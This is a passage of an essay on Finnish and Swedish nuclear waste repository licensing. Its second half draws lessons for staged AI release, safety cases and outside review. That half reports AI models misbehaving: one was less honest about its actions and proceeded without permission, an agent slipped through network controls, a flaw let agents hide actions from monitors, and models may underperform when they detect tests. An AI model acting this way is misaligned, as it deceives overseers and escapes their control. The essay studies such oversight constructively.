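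The critics did not change the design. Milkas had suggested titanium, tantalum alloys or copper mixed with tin, but SKB kept its nearly pure copper at the same thickness. The critics also did not persuade SSM, whose view of the repository stayed the same from 2018 to 2021.

Judging by the evidence from Äspö, SSM was probably right about the overall scale of corrosion, but it was less wise to turn down two small requests. MKG had proposed a new, simpler version of LOT to measure when the oxygen disappeared, which it argued would be neither expensive nor difficult. The researchers had asked for cross-sections of copper that SKB had already dug up. Either would have produced evidence on a point that Galson could not settle, and SSM had little reason to refuse if it was confident of the outcome.

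## From construction to operation, 2016 to 2026

When the Swedish government licensed its repository in January 2022, Posiva had been building at Olkiluoto for five years and had just applied for an operating licence. The Finnish government took almost five more years to grant the licence. By then SKB had cleared some forest at Forsmark and was waiting for SSM's permission to excavate.

### Digging at Olkiluoto

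Posiva started construction in December 2016. In September 2019 it began the encapsulation plant, the surface building where it will load and weld the canisters. It began digging the first five disposal tunnels in 2021, after STUK verified that it met the conditions for starting. Eurasia Review's *Work Starts On First Disposal Tunnel At Finnish Repository* describes a plan for about 100 tunnels, each up to 350 metres long, which Posiva will dig over the repository's century of operation. Each tunnel should hold about 30 canisters, depending on how much of the rock along it is sound enough.

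When STUK assessed the operating licence, nobody had seen most of the rock that will hold Finland's spent fuel, except through boreholes. STUK could inspect the first few tunnels, but for the other 95 or so it had to judge Posiva's procedure for accepting and rejecting rock, and trust that Posiva will apply it just as strictly in 2090.

Posiva also planned an underground rehearsal, the joint functional test, in a separate tunnel about 80 metres long with four canister holes. It scheduled the test for 2023 and, according to Eurasia Review, could receive an operating licence only afterwards. Posiva in fact received the licence before the test.

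### Why the review took four years

Posiva applied on 30 December 2021 for a licence running from March 2024 to the end of 2070. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, which was responsible for the application, invited comments from organisations, authorities and citizens in 2022. STUK began its review in May 2022, once it had enough material, and the ministry wanted its opinion by the end of 2023.

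In late 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, STUK said Posiva was progressing without major problems, only slightly slower than expected. In January 2024, STUK asked for another year to give its opinion. According to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, the ministry later moved the deadline to the end of 2025, and then to the end of June 2026 "if it is possible to do so by then". STUK missed the June date as well and gave its opinion on 4 August 2026, more than two and a half years after the original deadline.

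STUK's reasons included deficiencies in Posiva's documents and Posiva's continuing modifications to the plant, which required extensive updates to documents STUK was already reviewing. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case, and their effects on long-term safety still had to be analysed. It would not write its assessment until it had processed the final versions of the safety report, the technical operating conditions and the additional analyses for the safety case.

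In 2015 STUK had told Posiva to finalise its data earlier next time. Some changes were unavoidable, since Posiva was building and testing the plant during the review and would find things to improve. But each change reopened part of the safety argument, so Posiva could not reasonably complain that STUK was slow.

### The new clay

Posiva's most consequential change was to replace the clay material in its original plans. In December 2025, nearly four years after the application, STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Disposal of spent nuclear fuel can begin when it is known to be safe") reported that the new material's effects on long-term safety still needed assessment. STUK considered long-term safety the main remaining uncertainty, particularly the proof that the clay would perform.

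Swapping one clay for another may sound like a change of supplier, but bentonites from different deposits differ in how much swelling mineral they contain, which ions they carry and what impurities come with them. These differences affect most of the buffer's safety functions:

- The same density can produce a different swelling pressure, so Posiva cannot assume that a density which was sufficient for the old clay will keep water and microbes away from the canister.
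- The ions in the clay affect how easily dilute meltwater can wash it away.
- Impurities containing sulphur can become a source of sulphide.

Posiva therefore had to show again that the clay would perform as required, and then check whether the results changed its calculations for the canister and for any release. Laboratory tests can determine the swelling pressure fairly quickly, but predictions of erosion and chemical change over tens of thousands of years depend on models, and some of the evidence for those models comes from tests on other clays. The NEA's reviewers had told SKB in 2012 to learn more about how commercial bentonites differ, and the Finnish delay suggests that they were right.

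The Swedish dispute had been about copper for more than a decade, but clay delayed the Finnish licence at the end. Critics and reviewers had concentrated on whether the canister would last, while Posiva changed the clay barrier that the canister depends on. STUK insisted on new proof even though the delay was costly and embarrassing and the government was waiting. This is the best evidence in the Finnish record that its approval was meaningful. It is weaker evidence that STUK would have refused the licence, since a regulator can postpone a project for years without rejecting it.

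### The trial run

Between August 2024 and January 2025, Posiva rehearsed encapsulation with dummy fuel. *Snart klar* (2026), an article on the Norwegian engineering news site Tu.no, describes the process in normal operation. Staff will dry the fuel assemblies, lift them into a canister, fill it with argon and weld it shut. They will then check the weld with eddy currents and ultrasound, which can reveal flaws without cutting the metal.

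Posiva loaded and sealed four canisters in the trial. A lift carried them 430 metres down, a journey of about 50 minutes, and Posiva left them in an underground storage area.

STUK concentrated on the operating instructions and the organisation's performance, and concluded that Posiva must develop both further before the plant starts. STUK announced in its *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* that it had also stepped up its supervision of the organisation. These are ordinary findings for a new plant, but a bad instruction could lead to the same mistake in many canisters.

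The trial did not include the hardest part of the underground work. Posiva planned a second trial for late 2026, in which it would lower the same four canisters into holes, surround them with bentonite, fill the whole tunnel with clay and seal it with concrete. This appears to be the joint functional test once due in 2023.

The government therefore licensed the repository before anyone had carried out the full sequence with the plant's own equipment. Posiva had installed two heated canisters in its demonstration tunnel in 2018, so the task was not entirely new. The change of order probably makes little difference to safety, because STUK can still keep real fuel out of the tunnels if the rehearsal goes badly. But the ministers decided without seeing the result, and it is now up to STUK alone to judge it.

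### STUK's opinion and the licence

In its statement of 4 August 2026, STUK found that the facility met the safety requirements of the Nuclear Energy Act and Decree. It had assessed the plant's operation, long-term safety and the readiness of Posiva's organisation, and it saw no obstacle to a licence running until the end of 2070.

STUK proposed three conditions. Within ten years of receiving the licence, Posiva must both complete its first periodic safety assessment and update the long-term safety case to match the disposal system it brings into use. It must also submit detailed plans and a separate safety case for the cavern for low- and intermediate-level waste before building it, a matter already on STUK's list in 2015.

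The second condition comes closest to a reservation. It suggests that STUK expected the system in the tunnels to differ somewhat from the one described in the safety case it had just accepted. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so up to 600 of about 3,300 could be underground before the update is due. The real number will be lower, because Posiva has not started yet and will need time to reach full speed. Still, if the update uncovered a problem with the clay, Posiva would have to deal with canisters already surrounded by it. STUK argues that this is acceptable because the first years of operation will supply experience that nobody has. Ten years of operation will provide that experience with the machines and procedures, but will add very little to what is known about how the clay would behave in an ice age.

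Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced the government's decision on 22 October 2026. World Nuclear News gives the terms:

| Subject | What the licence allows or requires |
|---|---|
| Spent fuel | Up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium from Olkiluoto and Loviisa |
| Low- and intermediate-level waste | Up to 3,000 cubic metres, of which Posiva may bury at most 1,500 |
| Other Finnish radioactive waste | Limited amounts, including some from healthcare and research |
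| Review | A periodic safety assessment and an updated safety case within ten years |
| Records | Posiva must keep the essential data so that the state can use them after closure |

According to the ministry (TEM, 2026), Posiva had already joined the state fund that has collected money from the nuclear companies for waste management since 1988.

Posiva expects disposal to continue until the 2120s, about fifty years beyond the 2070 date in its application. A later government will therefore have to license the second half of the work. After closure, responsibility for the fuel passes to the state.

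Disposal did not begin when the licence was granted. In June the head of TVO had hoped to begin at the end of 2026 or, more likely, early in 2027. In August World Nuclear News quoted Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, calling readiness by the end of the year an "ambitious goal". Posiva gave no schedule when it received the licence, and Deutschlandfunk's *Finnland* (2026) confirmed on 23 October that there was no starting date.

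### Sweden's permits and the first work at Forsmark

In Sweden, the Land and Environment Court issued its permit for the repository and for the encapsulation plant in Oskarshamn on 24 October 2024. It added an enforcement order that let SKB begin work even if someone appealed.

The permit was appealed and became final only in October 2025, when the Supreme Court let it stand. SKB had already broken ground on 15 January. Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2026-06-16* (2026), a municipal progress report, lists the work done by October. SKB had felled trees, filled in an area of water, and begun building a store for excavated rock, a water treatment plant and a bridge to carry canisters over the power station's cooling canal. If the court had overturned the permit, the forest could not have been restored quickly, but SKB had not yet started on the rock that would hold the waste.

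SKB needs SSM's approval for that. It applied in January 2025 with the preliminary safety analysis report (PSAR), and in July 2026 SKB's *The review process* still described SSM as reviewing the report. SKB expects the repository to be ready for fuel after about ten years.

### What the PSAR has to add to SR-Site

SKB's main conclusion is the same as in SR-Site, but the PSAR also has to cover later work on copper and a buffer that SKB now assembles from smaller blocks.

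The PSAR still relies on borehole data to describe the rock at repository depth. SKB can collect more sulphide samples from the surface, but it cannot test its fracture model against exposed rock until SSM allows it to excavate.

SKB revised the PSAR's main report in December 2025, eleven months into SSM's review, so the Swedish regulator has also had to assess a document that was still changing.

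Meanwhile, in preparation for excavation, SSM sent draft conditions to SKB, the county administrative board and Östhammar for comment in February 2026. Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2026-04-28* (2026) reports that they mainly concern investigation programmes as SKB adapts the layout to the rock, and the use of certain materials. One covers how SKB will manage information before the final sealing. SSM proposed that the conditions take effect before it decides on the PSAR. This timing makes sense for the investigations, because excavation disturbs the groundwater and SKB can measure its original state only beforehand. The fact that SSM has drafted conditions suggests that it expects to approve the PSAR.

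SSM's handling of the extension to SFR, the existing repository for short-lived waste at Forsmark, suggests how it might approve the spent fuel repository. SSM approved SKB's safety report for the extension on 27 November 2024, with further conditions (Strålsäkerhetsmyndigheten, *Godkännande av SKB:s preliminära säkerhetsredovisning och beslut om ytterligare villkor*, 2024). SKB started blasting less than two months later and reached repository depth in March 2026, but it cannot build the most demanding vault, for intermediate-level waste, until SSM has approved a more detailed design. SSM could similarly let SKB dig the spent fuel repository's access tunnels before allowing work on the deposition tunnels.

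### The hold points still ahead

| Country | Next step | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Posiva buries the first spent fuel | Posiva finishes its tests, and STUK inspects the facility under section 20 of the Nuclear Energy Act and gives separate approval |
| Finland | Posiva builds the cavern for low- and intermediate-level waste | STUK receives detailed plans and a safety case |
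| Finland | Disposal continues after 2070 | The government grants another licence |
| Finland | Posiva closes the repository | Posiva updates the safety case again |
| Sweden | SKB starts tunnelling | SSM approves the PSAR |
| Sweden | SKB puts up buildings | Östhammar decides on building permits |
| Sweden | Trial operation | SSM approves a renewed safety report |
| Sweden | Routine operation | SSM approves a further version |
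| Sweden | SKB closes the repository | SSM and the government give permission |

The table omits Finland's ten-year safety case update because it is only a deadline, and Posiva may continue burying canisters while preparing it.

STUK's inspection is the last Finnish check before any spent fuel goes underground. A serious fault found before then would delay Posiva and cost it money, but correcting one found later might require retrieving canisters of spent fuel, which nobody has yet done.

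## What the Finnish and Swedish process could teach staged AI release

STUK's inspection before the first canister goes underground is a hold point, so Posiva may not take that step until STUK has approved the evidence for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have begun to build similar checks into staged release, where they give a new model to a few users and then widen access in steps. The furthest step is to publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then run and modify this open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back.

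The Finnish state controls Posiva's hold point. An AI company usually controls its own.

### How AI companies check a release

Twelve developers have published safety policies for their most capable models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

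OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. A model starts in sealed computing environments, then employees use it for practical work, and then outsiders get access. It needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

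AI researchers took the idea of a safety case from older industries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed four kinds of argument, the first being that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended such cases to companies and governments and cited aviation and nuclear power as precedents. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on safety assurance and law to argue that the foundations of these AI cases need rethinking.

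OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of nuclear power will be difficult. The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team must answer it. Any of several senior reviewers can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

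These rules are the closest thing in the industry to a repository programme. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover only training by reward. They do not cover the decision to let employees or the public use the model.

### What outsiders may examine

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work or safeguards. In May, METR (2026) published two more reviews, this time of Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material both times. METR published its opinions of both the earlier and later texts, so readers can see what changed.

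OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company tested gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its engineers retrained a model to be as dangerous as possible in fields such as biology and hacking, because an attacker could do the same with published weights. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results but did not repeat the experiments. OpenAI changed its procedure on their advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had refused the others.

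Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-level access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four groups may see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

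Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, complains that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and it expects to deepen these arrangements over time.

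The law mostly requires companies to assess and document their risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. Writing for OpenAI in September 2026, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements in the United States in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But nobody in government has to approve a release beforehand, whereas SSM must give its approval before SKB can tunnel.

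AI researchers often look to the nuclear industry for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys this work and finds that, on safety within one country, researchers borrow mostly from nuclear power stations, aviation, medicines and finance. One proposal in the survey would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below limits set beforehand, which is also the basic rule for a repository. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity as its case studies. Neither work lists waste disposal among its main examples, so the comparisons with repositories below appear to be new, and nobody has tested them in practice.

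### Practising before anything depends on the answer

The Swedish regulators raised more than 190 points about SR-Can while SKB had no licence at stake. In AI, the closest equivalent is a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in 2025 about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models already in use. Anthropic argued that the risk of the models sabotaging people was very low but not negligible, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument. METR then ran its own pilot in early 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

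Such exercises take little effort compared with the harm a mistake in a real safety case could do, and they teach both sides what a reviewer needs to see. The results so far are mixed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's later sabotage report generally clear, though some parts needed more analysis. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

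SKB rehearsed with the same rock and almost the same canister it later applied to use, so it could carry most corrections into SR-Site. An AI company rehearses with one model and releases another, which may have abilities the first lacked. Anthropic tried to address this in its pilot report by defining which future models its argument would also cover. For models outside that range, a rehearsal helps people get better at writing and reading safety cases but provides little evidence about the models themselves.

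That is still useful, because many of the faults in SR-Can were ordinary ones, such as unclear references and unsupported claims. A company could also base the trial case for its next model on a copy saved partway through training. OpenAI already gives outside testers early copies, so this would mostly mean asking for the written argument earlier.

### Approving a step while some proof is missing

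When STUK recommended the Finnish construction licence in 2015, it listed what Posiva still had to prove and by when. The closest AI parallel is OpenAI's published answers to the gpt-oss assessors. They describe what the company did with each recommendation before the release, but do not list work that it must finish before it may release anything else.

METR's finding on automated research had even less effect on what Anthropic could do, because METR published it in May 2026, three months after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The finding was not evidence that the model was dangerous, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. In Finland, however, STUK would have put such a finding on a list with a deadline, and the company would have had to address it before getting its next licence. That is a good reason to copy STUK's list, which would make gaps in the evidence public and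 make it awkward for the company to leave the same gap in its next report.

STUK could leave the copper question open because Posiva could not bury any fuel before the next licence. Releasing a model exposes people to its risks from the first day, so a developer cannot wait until a later stage, as Posiva did with copper, to settle whether its model helps people make weapons.

The list therefore works only for open questions whose answers could not lead to harm at the present stage. For example, while a model's weights stay on a company's own computers and the company does not sell retraining as a service, it may be able to leave open whether an attacker could remove the model's safeguards by retraining it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer leave that question open. For each open question, a reviewer should ask what would happen during the present stage if the answer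 turned out to be bad.

### Holding back the product until the proof exists

The Stipulation Act barred the owners of new Swedish reactors from starting them until they had a disposal plan, and the industry produced one in about eleven months. AI companies have recently held back products voluntarily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

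These were real sacrifices, but a company that imposes a pause can also end it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when the company announced that it had resumed training.

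Companies can also change their voluntary pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by AiNews, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Swedish reactor owners could not change their own requirements, because only parliament could amend the Act.

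There is a good case for putting the block into law, because it makes delay expensive for the only party that can supply the evidence. By late 2026 OpenAI was proposing something similar. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a plan under which companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a fixed level of capability. OpenAI did not specify how this requirement would be enforced.

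The main difficulty is that AI models lose value quickly. A reactor's owners can sell the same electricity after a two-year delay, but a model delayed that long will have been overtaken many times. An AI regulator would therefore face more pressure from each week of delay than SKI did in 1978, and SKI still accepted evidence that seven of its eight geologists had found insufficient. The Swedish owners also had no foreign competitor ready to take their customers. OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

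The Act's wording also caused a problem. It required absolute safety, which nobody could prove, so officials quietly applied a weaker test. A similar problem could arise with the capability levels, which OpenAI suggests basing partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values. If a law relied on perplexity alone, the regulator would have to either trust the company's figure or apply a test the law did not mention.

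Blocking only the widest form of access would reduce the commercial pressure, because a company could keep selling access to a model running on its own computers while it gathered the evidence needed to publish the weights.

### Reviewers who can do the work themselves

SKI learned to check SKB's calculations by making its own. Some AI evaluators also do their own investigations. METR and Redwood, for example, found a weakness in OpenAI's system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. A reviewer who had only read OpenAI's description of its safeguards would probably have missed it.

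For gpt-oss, OpenAI judged a review of methods more useful than independent tests, because few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment and staff for the worst-case experiments. This is probably true, but SKI also began without the necessary skills and acquired them through SITE-94. Government AI institutes could similarly practise retraining existing open-weight models, which takes much less computing power than building a new one. They would then know which choices make a test look better or worse.

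It is doubtful that such practice would carry over to the newest models. Water flows through fractures and sulphide attacks copper according to the same laws in a small model repository as in a large one. OpenAI, however, names the "emergent complexity at each new level" of capability as a reason AI safety cases are difficult, so an institute that studied only smaller models could miss the behaviour that matters most. It would also need access to the newest models and enough computing time to run experiments on them.

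Independent calculations can also mislead if they all simplify the system in the same way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Final thoughts* (2025) describes a tension between overall assessments of repositories and the science of what happens close to the waste. Some specialists had concluded from the assessments that the durability of the fuel or glass hardly affects safety. In response, the article discusses why a repository needs more than one barrier.

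An AI safety case could have the same problem. If the calculation assumes that monitoring catches nearly every harmful act, the model's own tendencies will seem unimportant. A reviewer should repeat the analysis with the monitoring removed. SKB did this with its barriers, calculating the effects of missing canisters and clay.

### Who appoints the reviewers

The Swedish government, not SKB, asked for the NEA's review of SR-Site. In AI, the developer normally chooses the outside reviewer, decides what the reviewer may see and signs the contract.

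OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing work that drew on confidential information, including its unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

Apollo's 2026 agreement with OpenAI is better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, but it may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

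Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, which could bring Anthropic closer to the Swedish arrangement. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not asked for one for the August 2026 report.

If a government chose the reviewers, a company could not drop one for being too critical. The government could also appoint people from countries with no stake in the company's success. The NEA's team could tell Sweden that SKB's document control was below the norm elsewhere. No single AI company can compare itself with others in this way, because it sees only its own files.

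Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to international review for AI than for the repository. SKB published SR-Site, so ten foreign reviewers could read the whole argument without creating a security risk. An AI safety case may describe how to defeat the model's safeguards or where a company's computers are vulnerable. Governments that treat advanced AI as a matter of national security will also hesitate to let foreign reviewers examine it.

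*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) proposes a compromise that would solve part of the problem. Developers would publish the structure of the argument, its assumptions and limits, and at least some of the evidence. If they withheld something, they would say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The paper also recommends a continuing exchange with reviewers rather than a single round of comments. SSM had this kind of exchange with SKB, sending it about 60 requests for information.

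### Paying people to disagree

Sweden made reactor owners pay into a fund that supported environmental groups opposed to their plans. AI has a partial equivalent. OpenAI's training rules require a written dissent from a colleague, and the company offers its outside assessors money. But the colleague works for OpenAI, and the assessors agree their scope with the company. MKG, one of the groups the Swedish fund supported, chose its own questions and kept asking them for more than a decade, even when SSM considered the matter closed.

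A levy on large AI developers could fund similar groups, with a public body distributing the money so that no company could punish a group for asking awkward questions. Volunteers rarely have time to read every risk report closely, and academics move on to other subjects. The Swedish critics were useful even though the evidence from Äspö did not support their most pessimistic forecasts.

The KTH researchers could test their claim with copper foil, water and a good pressure gauge. A critic of a closed AI model can test only what the company allows. With an open-weight model, the critic can test almost anything, but usually only after the weights are published, when a discovery can no longer stop the release. Critics therefore need the weights before release, but every additional copy could leak.

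Independent critics' findings about AI models may also be dangerous to publish. A paper on copper corrosion does not help anyone damage a repository, but a clear account of how to bring out a model's worst abilities gives readers instructions for doing so. Some of the most important criticism would have to remain confidential for a time, and the public would lose part of the benefit of having independent critics.

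### Time, attack and recall

STUK took about 51 months, from May 2022 to August 2026, to review Posiva's operating licence application. The review began before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. No AI company could wait 51 months for a review, and by the time it was finished, hardly anyone would still be using the model it described.

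But much of STUK's delay came from changes that Posiva made during the review, above all the new clay. A reviewer works faster on something that stays the same. A company can freeze the weights it intends to publish, which makes an open-weight model better suited to careful review than a hosted service that the company alters repeatedly.

AI models also differ from the rock at Forsmark in that they may deliberately perform badly when they detect a test. OpenAI's training rules require developers to track whether models recognise tests. GPT-5's assessors could read some of its step-by-step reasoning, which helped them look for such behaviour.

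Another difference is that an AI safety case has to deal with intelligent people who search for the weakest point and share it when they find it, whereas SKB does not have to plan for people deliberately breaking into its repository.

SKB could average its results over random fracture networks because no adversary picks the worst one. Someone attacking an AI model would look for the attack that does the most harm, so an average over possible attacks is a poor measure of the danger. SKB's calculations with whole barriers missing are a better guide for AI testing. A tester can assume that attackers have already removed the safeguards and ask what the model could then help the attackers do.

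*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes this kind of testing for an open multilingual model. The developers made altered copies of each candidate model, suppressing its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and gave outside evaluators access to them. They also carried out a manual evaluation in which a single risk that was both likely and severe was enough to block the release.

Posiva could dig up a canister, though at considerable cost, while a company can withdraw a hosted model much more easily. According to IT之家, OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also tested a new monitoring system by replaying internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be of low severity.

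Nothing like this is possible once a model's weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible and argues that this makes everything a developer does beforehand matter more. Publishing the weights is therefore more final than closing a repository. It can also happen within months of training, whereas Posiva will have about a century of experience before it seals the last tunnel.

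### An open-weight release with three hold points

Suppose a company has finished training a model and wants to publish its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has a middle "yellow zone" for models whose risks are tolerable only with safeguards. Developers can release such a model in stages, to vetted researchers or through a hosted service, while they evaluate whether to publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that government AI institutes should lead in setting thresholds and test methods. The scheme below combines these ideas with the Finnish and Swedish steps. The figures are invented.

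The company first needs a limit that somebody else can check. Suppose that the test consists of questions about practical problems in laboratory biology, and that the best open-weight model already available answers 50 per cent of them correctly. The rules have two parts:

- With 95 per cent confidence, the most dangerous version that testers can make of the new model must be no more than 5 percentage points better than the best model already public.
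- Whatever other companies have published, that version must score below 60 per cent.

The company retrains its model to be as dangerous as possible, and the result scores 51 per cent on 500 questions. The measured difference is 1 point, but with so few questions its standard error is about 3.2 points. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 6.2 points, so the model fails. If the company used 2,000 questions and got the same scores, the upper estimate would be 3.6 points and the model would pass. The company has to do enough testing to prove its claim, just as SKB and Posiva have to prove theirs.

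Both limits are necessary. If each new model could be a few points better than the last, a series of releases could raise the public level by 20 points without any single release failing. The open-weight framework similarly asks developers to check whether the cumulative trend has changed what the threshold should be.

Comparison with other models can also be falsely reassuring, because a new model could look harmless beside them and still have an expert's knowledge. In OpenAI's tests before the 2025 release of gpt-oss, the larger model scored 1.2 points below the company's best closed model on practical biological knowledge. The best models were all within about 5 points of the estimated score of human experts.

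| Hold point | Evidence | Reviewer | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before customers use the model on the company's computers | Results for the normal model, a copy that no longer refuses requests, and a copy retrained to be as dangerous as possible | A government AI institute, which repeats one important test itself | Stop if the model breaks either limit or the institute cannot reproduce the result |
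| Before vetted teams download a copy | Two months of records showing how people misused the model and whether the safeguards worked; checks on the teams' computer security | A panel appointed by the government, with some foreign members and access to the confidential evidence | Stop if any open question would become dangerous after a leak |
| Before the company publishes the weights | Three months of attempts by the vetted teams, including publicly funded critics, to bring out dangerous abilities | The regulator, after public comment on the parts of the case that are safe to publish | Stop if any team breaks a limit, or if a bad answer to any open question would require a recall |

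If a model fails at the first hold point, the company could still ask to offer it only as a hosted service, where monitoring and filters remain in place. But it would have to give up its plan to publish the weights.

The records from hosted use mainly show what people try to do. They are a poor guide to what would happen after publication, because the company's filters stop many attempts and its staff can close accounts. The vetted teams need their own copies of the weights to find out what an attacker could do without those controls. The weights could leak from these teams, so the panel has to look for questions that would be dangerous to leave open if even one copy were stolen.

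At the first two hold points, the reviewers could approve the step and list further work, as STUK did in 2015. They should not do this at the last one, because the company could do nothing useful with a bad result that arrived after the release. That approval should lapse if, before the release, somebody publishes a substantially better method of retraining models, since the teams would have tested against weaker attacks than the public could then make.

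If each of the three reviews took a month, the whole process would take about eight months, compared with STUK's 51. Customers could use the model after the first month, so the company would earn money during most of the wait. Eight months is still a long time for a developer whose product may soon be obsolete, and some companies would prefer to publish nothing.

The scheme fails if it binds only careful companies. If a developer in another country publishes a model that scores 65 per cent, keeping a model that scores 58 per cent in review for another three months protects hardly anyone. The regulator would then have to decide whether the ceiling still served a purpose, under pressure from every company waiting for review. Sweden did not have this problem in 1977, because its reactors could sell power at home whatever other countries did with their waste.
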